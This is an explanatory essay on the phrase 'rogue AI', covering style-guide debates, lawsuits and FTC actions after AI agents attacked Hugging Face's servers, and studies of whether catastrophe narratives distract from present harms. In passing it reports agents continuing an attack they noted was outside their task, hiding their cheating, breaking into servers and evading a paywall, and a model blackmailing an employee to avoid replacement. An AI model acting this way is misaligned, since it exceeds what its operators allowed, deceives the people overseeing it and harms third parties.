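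Emily Bender and Nanna Inie give a better argument for the objection in Tech Policy Press. They classify the words that make AI sound human, and they put "ignore" in the largest group, words for thinking or feeling, because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. By the same reasoning, only something that can obey can go rogue.

However, obeying does not require a mind in the sense that AP meant. A bank calls a trader rogue for making unauthorised deals, which it can identify from its records without knowing what the trader was thinking. Investigators can judge an AI agent the same way, by comparing what it did with what its operator permitted. AP's own vocabulary allows for this. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, the edition released in May describes AI agents as systems that act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution.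 Anything that acts on someone's behalf can exceed what that person authorised, and "rogue" is a short way to describe that.

This defence works best when speakers say which conduct they mean. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, objects that headlines about rogue AI suggest systems that plot in secret, whereas safety researchers mean something more mundane. He compares an agent to a navigation program told to get a driver to the airport as fast as possible, with no rule against driving through a park. The comparison describes a badly specified goal quite well, but "obedience" is the wrong word for the July attack, because some of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task's scope and continued anyway.

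AP's ban on attributing human characteristics to AI can also make misalignment sound like malfunction. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warns that humanising language can exaggerate perceived threats, and Brookings criticises headlines in which AI systems "lie", "scheme" or "want" things. These verbs can mislead, but a reporter who refused to write that the agents hid their cheating might write instead that the logs were incomplete. The concealment is a large part of the evidence that this was misalignment, and engineers would respond to it differently from a logging fault.

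AP's prohibition is less useful than its advice that journalists explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Following that advice, a reporter might write that OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, that it had weakened their safeguards, and that hundreds of them broke into another company's servers without permission. A legislator would learn more from that description than from the phrase "rogue AI", and it avoids any claim about whether AI has a mind.

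Journalists will probably keep using the phrase anyway. The summary of *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026), an AP story that Scripps News ran on its website on 12 November, mentioned fears that AI "could go rogue and escape human control". Scripps, rather than AP, may have written that line.

### Whether an intelligent machine would question an absurd order

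Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, reject both the term "rogue AI" and the idea behind it. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they write that the usual fear is of a machine that pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it would deceive, blackmail or remove anyone in its way. They argue that such a machine could not also be generally intelligent.

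Archer and Suhendra start with chess engines, which carry out their task literally even when a game is pointless. This does no harm because a chess engine operates in a closed world, where the goal is fixed and every position is legal. A system that acts in the real world needs to cope with situations its builders did not foresee. Archer and Suhendra argue that this includes noticing when a plan no longer makes sense, stepping back and clarifying the instruction. They conclude that a generally intelligent machine would have this ability, and so would not carry out a ruinous order literally.

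Archer and Suhendra's argument would rule out Bengio's 2023 example of an AI that tackles climate change by designing a deadly virus, because a system that understood the world well enough to do this would also recognise that nobody had asked for it.

They do not think that current language models have this understanding. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue a story in the direction it is already going and cannot experience it as absurd. They therefore see signs of the models' limited intelligence in the attack on Hugging Face and in a much-discussed case in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. They accept that such systems are risky.

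The standard reply is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. A system might therefore understand exactly what its makers meant and still do something else because it has a different goal.

Human beings are good evidence that an agent can understand what others want and still act against it. A rogue trader usually knows what the bank wants, and someone who reflects carefully on a plan to defraud pensioners may only become better at it. Reflection helps people notice when a plan conflicts with their own aims, but it does not guarantee that those aims are good.

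The July attack is harder to interpret. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Salvaggio, 2026), the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio quotes a line that METR found in one agent's reasoning. The agent wrote that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking, and then "We should continue." A supporter of the orthogonality thesis could say that the agent recognized the limits of its task but was not moved by them. Archer and Suhendra could cite the remark about peers to argue that the agent was extending a plot that other agents had begun.

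If agents attack companies because they are not yet intelligent enough to question a plan, more intelligent models may be safer. But if they do so because of what training rewards, more intelligent models with the same aims would be more dangerous, and developers would have to change the training. The orthogonality thesis does not settle which explanation is right. It is about what could happen rather than how often it will, so Archer and Suhendra may still be right that general competence tends to bring some ability to question orders.

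Even if they are, the contradiction they describe applies only to a machine that is both generally intelligent and mindlessly literal. The agents in July were far from fitting that description and still took over dozens of servers. A legislator who has to protect a hospital from such agents does not need to know whether they are truly intelligent.

### Whether the word excuses the company

The journalist Eoin Higgins made the objection with the most political force, arguing in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) that the term lets companies such as OpenAI "off the hook". He was writing about incidents OpenAI had disclosed that month, in which agents doing routine data collection got into Australian and American government databases after failing to get the information by ordinary means. Higgins takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and he saw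 no sign that OpenAI had prohibited hacking. He writes that the company could simply have told the agents to stay out of private servers.

That may be fair about the data collection, where nobody outside OpenAI had seen the full instructions, but it poorly describes the Hugging Face attack, in which agents recognised that they were going beyond the task. His remedy is also harder than it sounds. PocketOS's coding agent had explicit safety rules and broke them. An instruction helps only if the agent reliably follows it, and a misaligned agent may not.

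Higgins is right that a company can shift blame onto its software, but it can do this without the word "rogue". He quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". That sentence doesn't use "rogue", but it still presents the agents as having done something wrong and the company as merely having found out.

Salvaggio makes a more detailed case, based on the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. He attributes the attack to decisions by OpenAI, which had removed safeguards, set tasks that no model had ever solved, and left the agents a route to the internet through an internal service. He suggests "off leash" in place of "rogue". His term describes the missing safeguards better, but it loses the implication that the agents themselves are dangerous, which a developer may still need to know even when it removed the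 safeguards itself.

News stories described 1,200 agents on the message board, but Salvaggio explains that these were mostly copies of one model rather than separate actors. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal model. When many copies of the same program misbehave, the process that trained it may be at fault. That puts responsibility on the developer and gives engineers a place to look for the cause.

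People can call an AI "rogue" and still want its developer held responsible. Josh Hawley, who chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing, summed up his position there as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to Liu. Higgins disagrees with him about the word but agrees about who should pay. Roll Call noted that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, so he had little to gain by protecting developers.

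Calling an AI "rogue" can even make the company look worse. Law360 reported a lawsuit over the July attack under the headline *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The allegation is damaging because a company is more responsible for harm from a system it knew was dangerous than for harm it had no warning of.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". They also write that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Loss of control" suits a plaintiff better than "rogue" because it implies that somebody had, or should have had, control.

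The lawyers also write that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", which is compatible with calling the attack foreseeable. If someone leaves a tiger's gate open, a zookeeper can foresee the danger without being able to predict what the tiger will do.

The excuse that Higgins fears is more likely to affect people who see only a headline. Researchers can find out whether it does only by testing how readers respond.

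### Experiments on humanlike descriptions and blame

Psychologists have tested the broader question of whether people assign responsibility differently when a machine seems human. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the example of a portrait that an artists' collective made with AI and sold at Christie's in 2018 for more than $430,000. People who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility for the work. Describing the AI to some readers as a tool and to others as an agent changed how humanlike it seemed and how they divided credit among the people involved, including the artist and the technologists.

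The second part of the study is good evidence that a description can shift responsibility, because the researchers controlled the wording. But credit for a painting differs from blame for a break-in, and a technologist who gets more credit when a machine seems clever might also get more blame when it does harm.

An older experiment suggests that making a machine seem human can protect it from blame. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and others had the same self-driving car with a female voice and the name Iris. Everyone then had an accident that another driver caused. People with the nameless self-driving car blamed their car more than people with Iris blamed theirs. The name and voice made the car seem more competent, which is roughly the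 opposite of what the word "rogue" suggests.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, comes closest to what Higgins fears. Joo showed people real cases in which an AI system had done something wrong, such as attaching racist labels to photographs, and asked how much they blamed the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. In some versions, Joo gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. They gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but they blamed the company no less when they rated each party separately.

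So whether a humanlike description excuses the company may depend on how the question is worded. Readers asked "Whose fault was it, the AI's or OpenAI's?" are prompted to shift blame from one to the other, unlike readers asked "Should OpenAI pay for the damage?" A headline that names only a rogue AI is closer to the first question, which gives Higgins some support, but Hawley's hearing repeatedly addressed the second.

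Joo's example of racist photo labels is also relevant to bias. If a humanlike description draws blame away from a company whose product mislabels black people, the company may face less pressure to fix it, even though nobody would call the product rogue.

These experiments gave machines names, voices and hobbies, or called them agents. None tested the word "rogue", which implies disobedience rather than charm, so its effect on blame could be larger, smaller or the opposite.

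### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, shares Higgins's suspicion. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, at a Reuters event on 25 September, described humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said nobody asks, "What do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what a person told it to do.

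The comparison suits misuse better than misalignment. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a water utility and the agent does so, the criminal is clearly responsible. But OpenAI told its agents to solve puzzles, and they attacked Hugging Face. Ferguson addressed that kind of case more directly in an interview, reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. He suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test results in a hack. Under that rule, OpenAI would not escape liability by showing that its agents went beyond their instructions.

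Ferguson had earlier been lenient towards developers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. He argued that the agency needed proof of substantial injury and should not punish a developer for a general-purpose tool that customers could misuse. The FTC withdrew the penalty the following year, after he became chair. His dissent is consistent with his stance on agents, since Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents.

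On 30 September, the day of the Senate hearing, an FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency will also question METR, which investigated incidents for both companies. Zweifel-Keegan describes METR as a target of the investigation, while the Milwaukee Sun's account is consistent with METR being mainly a source of information. The difference matters because a nonprofit that expects to become a target may be slower to agree to examine incidents.

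The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and neither category depends on whether an AI has a mind. But Ferguson's own argument in the Rytr case could make an unfairness claim difficult. If unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, the agency would have to find consumers whom the July attack hurt, and the known victim was a company. A deception claim might work better if the agency could show that a developer had told the public its tests were secure when they were not. Ferguson also said that this was not the time for new laws, and Hawley disagrees.

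### Lawsuits and the problem of intent

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether through its staff or its agents. It did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

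LASST relies on a section of California's Civil Code that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section, which covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. These defendants cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Zaharoff's (2026) review of California's new AI laws describes the section in the same terms. A company therefore cannot defend itself in a California civil case solely by claiming that its AI went rogue.

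But the section removes only one excuse, and LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to people who act "knowingly and without permission". LASST alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

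In this case, the dispute over language could work against the critics. If a court accepted that agents can know things, and that their knowledge counts as OpenAI's, the agents' written reasoning would be strong evidence for LASST. If AP is right that AI systems understand nothing, LASST has to rely on what people at OpenAI knew. That may be harder, because OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over. OpenAI's lawyers might therefore want to call the agents mere tools, although Higgins and Ferguson assume that humanlike language protects companies.

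LASST may also struggle to show that it was harmed. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered an injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said his group sued because Hugging Face was not acting.

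Two suits in November widened the dispute. Four nonprofits, with Whitmer among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) groups many incidents as "loss of control" events in which models acted without human intervention. Its examples include the Hugging Face attack, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. A company can usually stop an agent that evades a paywall, so the plaintiffs use "loss of control" about as loosely as headline writers use "rogue".

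California Attorney General Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), of being a public nuisance. The case is mostly about what OpenAI knew, promised and failed to monitor, so Bonta's lawyers do not have to show that any agent intended harm. They are also in a better position than LASST, since a state does not have to show that its own staff lost working hours.

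Criminal law is where the agents' independence might protect someone, because prosecutors must prove intent, a point Paul Ohm raised at the "Rogue AI" hearing. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not persons, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant them to do it. A prosecutor could therefore prove a break-in but find nobody with the required intent. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) likewise finds that hacking law assumes a human intruder and that Congress may need to act. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may offer no clear answer.

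That gap matters for misalignment but hardly at all for misuse. The attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey intended to get in, and hacking law applies whatever tool an attacker uses. Legislators who associate "rogue AI" with criminals may conclude that existing law is adequate, while those who think of the July agents may agree with Ohm that it needs amending. Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill would cover both kinds of case.

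California's rule about autonomous AI is broader than any of these cases. It is not limited to hacking, and the text that LASST's lawyers quote doesn't mention rogue behaviour or loss of control. If a lending program turned down black applicants and one of them sued, the lender could not defend itself by saying that the program had learned to do so on its own. The applicant would still have to sue under a law against discrimination, but California and the federal government have had such laws for decades.

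## Evidence on whether one AI risk draws attention from another

Critics of the word "rogue" say that it shifts blame from a company to its machine. A more common criticism of talk about catastrophic or future AI risk is that it takes attention away from current harms, such as biased lending decisions. Experts were making this distraction claim before the debates of 2023. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make them "where the greatest risk lies". People argued about the claim for years with little data, but researchers have since tested parts of it.

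### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" can mean several things, so the distraction claim is really four claims:

- **Public concern:** people who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms.
- **News space:** editors who run stories about catastrophe run fewer about present harms.
- **Legislators' time:** politicians who hold hearings and write bills on catastrophe do less about present harms.
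- **Money:** funders who pay for work on catastrophe pay for less work on present harms.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, because some kinds of attention are scarcer than others. Senators who spend an hour of a hearing on runaway machines cannot spend that hour on lending programs. Worry is less limited, and a parent can fear both a chatbot that befriends a child and a machine that nobody can switch off. News space and money fall in between. An editor can make room for more AI stories by cutting stories on other subjects, and a donor worried about extinction may never have considered giving money to fight bias.

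All four claims also depend on what would have happened otherwise. The evidence must show that bias gets less attention than it would have if nobody had talked about catastrophe, not just that it gets little.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, lists three effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, more prominence for technology executives, and companies steering public discussion towards the future. For each effect, it considers separately whether the effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms, but companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

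### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

In June 2023, a few months after the pause letter, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risks, the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money and legislators' attention.

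Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* suggested how one risk could draw attention from others. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so it tends to collect in one place. This is plausible, and it would explain why a few famous signatories could have a large effect. However, the researchers worried that AI extinction would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, rather than from bias. The same mechanism could also help the victims of bias, if people who start paying attention to AI for one reason then notice its other harms.

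Politicians made the claim too. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks the Lords meant included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are mostly forms of misuse, so even people who agree that catastrophe is a distraction may disagree about which risks it draws attention from.

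By 2026, critics had to respond to a real attack as well as to predictions. On 28 September, two days before the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that month. He counts at least one such episode a year since the pause letter, and attributes this one to the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He also objects to metaphors such as "rogue agency", which he thinks "misdirect public concern" and derail laws by leading people to regulate an imaginary mind instead of an unreliable statistical tool.

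Houser (2026) makes a different version of the claim in *The Other AIs*, published the same day. She accepts that the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated a dangerous technology, but argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss "what its makers are choosing to do with it right now". She calls superintelligent AI an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until nobody has it.

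Houser's version could be true even if the 2023 version is false, because it concerns two ways of discussing the same event, one centred on the agents and the other on the company that weakened their safeguards. It describes officials poorly, since Hawley's hearing and the California lawsuit both focused on what OpenAI had done, and Houser welcomes that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation. Her version may be more accurate about the public, most of whom never read a complaint or watched a hearing.

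Academic critics make the broadest version of the claim. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe the view that talk of uncontrollable AI uses "intellectual, regulatory and material resources" that could be put to better use elsewhere. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many made bold claims with little support, and few considered the power of large technology companies. These findings are a good reason to expect more of such papers, but a review of published work cannot show what the researchers, or anyone else, would otherwise have worked on.

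### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. No one took part in more than one experiment. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

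Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

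Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. "Likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. If the distraction claim is right about public concern, the group that read about catastrophe should have rated immediate risks lower than the group that read nothing.

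The table shows how ratings differed between those two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The p-values here are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and that many tests are likely to produce some low p-values by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
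|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
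| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made participants think AI was more capable of causing one, which shows that they were reading the headlines. But the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven effects on this concern were increases, including the only clearly significant one, which was in Study 1.

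The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction claim predicts. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Based on its published figures, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the result. The fall in Study 2 may have been due to chance, the British participants, or the format, since people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about each type of risk and people in Study 3 rated all of them. The paper's title states that the narratives "do not distract", which is a little stronger than the text's finding of no "consistent evidence" that they do.

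Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. In the University of Zurich's statement about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Rating a catastrophe for humanity about the same as biased decisions is odd, so some participants may have been expressing general unease rather than carefully comparing outcomes.

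Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had criticised Microsoft over Bing's chatbot, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias had often benefited from each other's work, though they were reluctant to cooperate.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas someone who follows the news may see hundreds over several years. A small effect could grow with repetition, or people could get used to the warnings and ignore them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected their data in 2024, before any AI agent had attacked a company on its own, and a threat might draw more attention away from other concerns once it has happened.

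The design also reveals little about what happens when attention is scarce. It tests the distraction claim using separate ratings for each risk, so a participant could rate every risk highly, whereas an editor with one front page or a senator with one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction among individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes herself was fairly careful on this point, telling her university that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

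### Asking people to choose between messages

Campaigners have run a survey that comes closer to a forced choice between risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 about which messages on AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so they could not rate every message as important.

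Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children were close behind, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

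These results don't show that present harms in general are more compelling than future ones. Bias was not among the themes. The nearest theme was inequality, which respondents often chose as least compelling, and Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias may seem abstract and remote from daily life. On this evidence, a campaigner against biased lending programs might do little better than one who warns about extinction, and both might be competing with campaigners who talk about jobs.

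Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI, and the paper is meant to help with that. But the team was also reporting that the message closest to its own concern had failed, since its members want laws that reduce catastrophic risk and count themselves among the people first moved to act by warnings of mortal danger. The team chose the wording of all 18 messages, and with only three per theme, one bad sentence can affect the ranking. The mental health theme lost many points because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning respondents picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

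The results also measure only what people say would motivate them. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the risk with politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. So the highest-scoring theme may not produce the most letters to Congress.

The test doesn't show whether one message weakens another, since every participant saw messages on several themes and nobody measured their concern before and after. But if ordinary Americans find extinction warnings as unpersuasive as the test suggests, the warnings probably aren't drawing many of them away from causes they would otherwise have supported.

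Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention will spread in the opposite direction. A campaign about teenagers whom chatbots encouraged to kill themselves might lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help against catastrophic risks. They accept that the campaign might instead lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would do little to stop AI agents from attacking other companies.

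### Laws, searches, followers and grants after 2023

Evidence of what happened to attention outside experiments has to come from records. In late 2023, an AI governance specialist examined whether AI's present harms had lost attention since that spring. The specialist, who disclosed being closer to the people worried about extinction than to those worried about bias, concluded that five kinds of evidence together gave some reason to think this had not happened yet.

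The evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. But at the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The analyst considered this weak evidence of crowding out, because an international summit might reasonably concentrate on global dangers.

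These examples show that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but we can't tell from them how much politicians would have done without the warnings of extinction. Introducing a bill also takes far less time than passing one.

Google searches for prominent critics of AI bias, and for the organisations they work for, were mostly as common after the spring of 2023 as before, or more so. The analyst also built a statistical model of searches since January 2022, to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics once general interest in AI was taken into account. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, the model associated this with these changes:

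| Search topic | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

The range for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, which suggests a small loss of interest there, although the analyst treated copyright as the only possible case of a present harm losing interest. Neither figure is strong evidence. Most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, and the model assumes that nothing outside it affects both searches about extinction and searches about the other topic. A single news story could easily affect both, for example by quoting someone who fears extinction alongside Bender, who doesn't.

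Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the 2023 alarm about extinction as before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained unusually many at about that time. This suggests that a debate about extinction can make its opponents better known. But people may have followed them to read arguments about extinction, not because they were interested in the critics' original subject.

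Grants are the most direct evidence about funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, compared with about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Ford also raised its annual funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harms to communities, from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, Kamala Harris announced a $200 million commitment by ten philanthropies that also planned to fund work on present harms.

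However, the analyst's list covers only two funders and three organisations, and two grants from 2021 have no successor in it. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the funding decisions may have begun before the alarm. The figures also leave out funding for work on catastrophe in the same period. Spending on bias could rise every year and still be lower than if no donors had moved to another cause.

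The fifth kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution. The analyst was rightly unsure what to make of it. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and arguably deserves far more attention than it gets. Rich countries had also reduced much of their air pollution before they took up climate change, whereas no country has dealt with AI bias in that way.

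This evidence stops in late 2023. Search data from Trippenbach and colleagues run to September 2025 and show a similar pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about it, but they were rare even then, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure, as the team admits, but these suggest that one identifiable victim raised public interest in regulation more than the Bletchley summit did.

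### Polls after the Hugging Face attack

Several organisations polled Americans in September 2026, when "rogue" agents were in the news almost every day. If real attacks by AI agents had drawn public concern away from other harms, signs of it should have appeared then.

The most useful question asked people which of two AI risks concerned them more. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the day of the "Rogue AI" hearing, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. Although only a third put autonomous agents first, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

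The same poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University polls had put the figure at 44% in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. The rise came before the attack, and opinion on this question barely changed afterwards. In March, Quinnipiac also found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, so many people already had a more ordinary reason for pessimism.

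Another poll does show a small rise. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of adults thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the change could be due to chance. The same poll found that 73% thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. This is some evidence against Houser's fear that people would hold mysterious machines responsible instead of the companies, although the question named the companies, which reminded people of them.

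*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults from late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job, then brought up *The Terminator*. "People relate to that," he said. At least in his case, thinking about the film did not displace the fear of self-driving trucks.

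CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's possible effects on politics or the economy more than climate change or cyberterrorism, even though AI-assisted attacks had been a leading story for months.

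These polls fit Hoes and Gilardi's result, since people seem able to worry about several AI risks at once. But the polls are weaker evidence, because most of the questions have no earlier figures for comparison, and jobs, politics and cybersecurity were all in the news for other reasons. None of these figures measures concern about bias, so concern about biased lending, for example, could have fallen even while concern about jobs and runaway agents was high.

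### Experiments on wording

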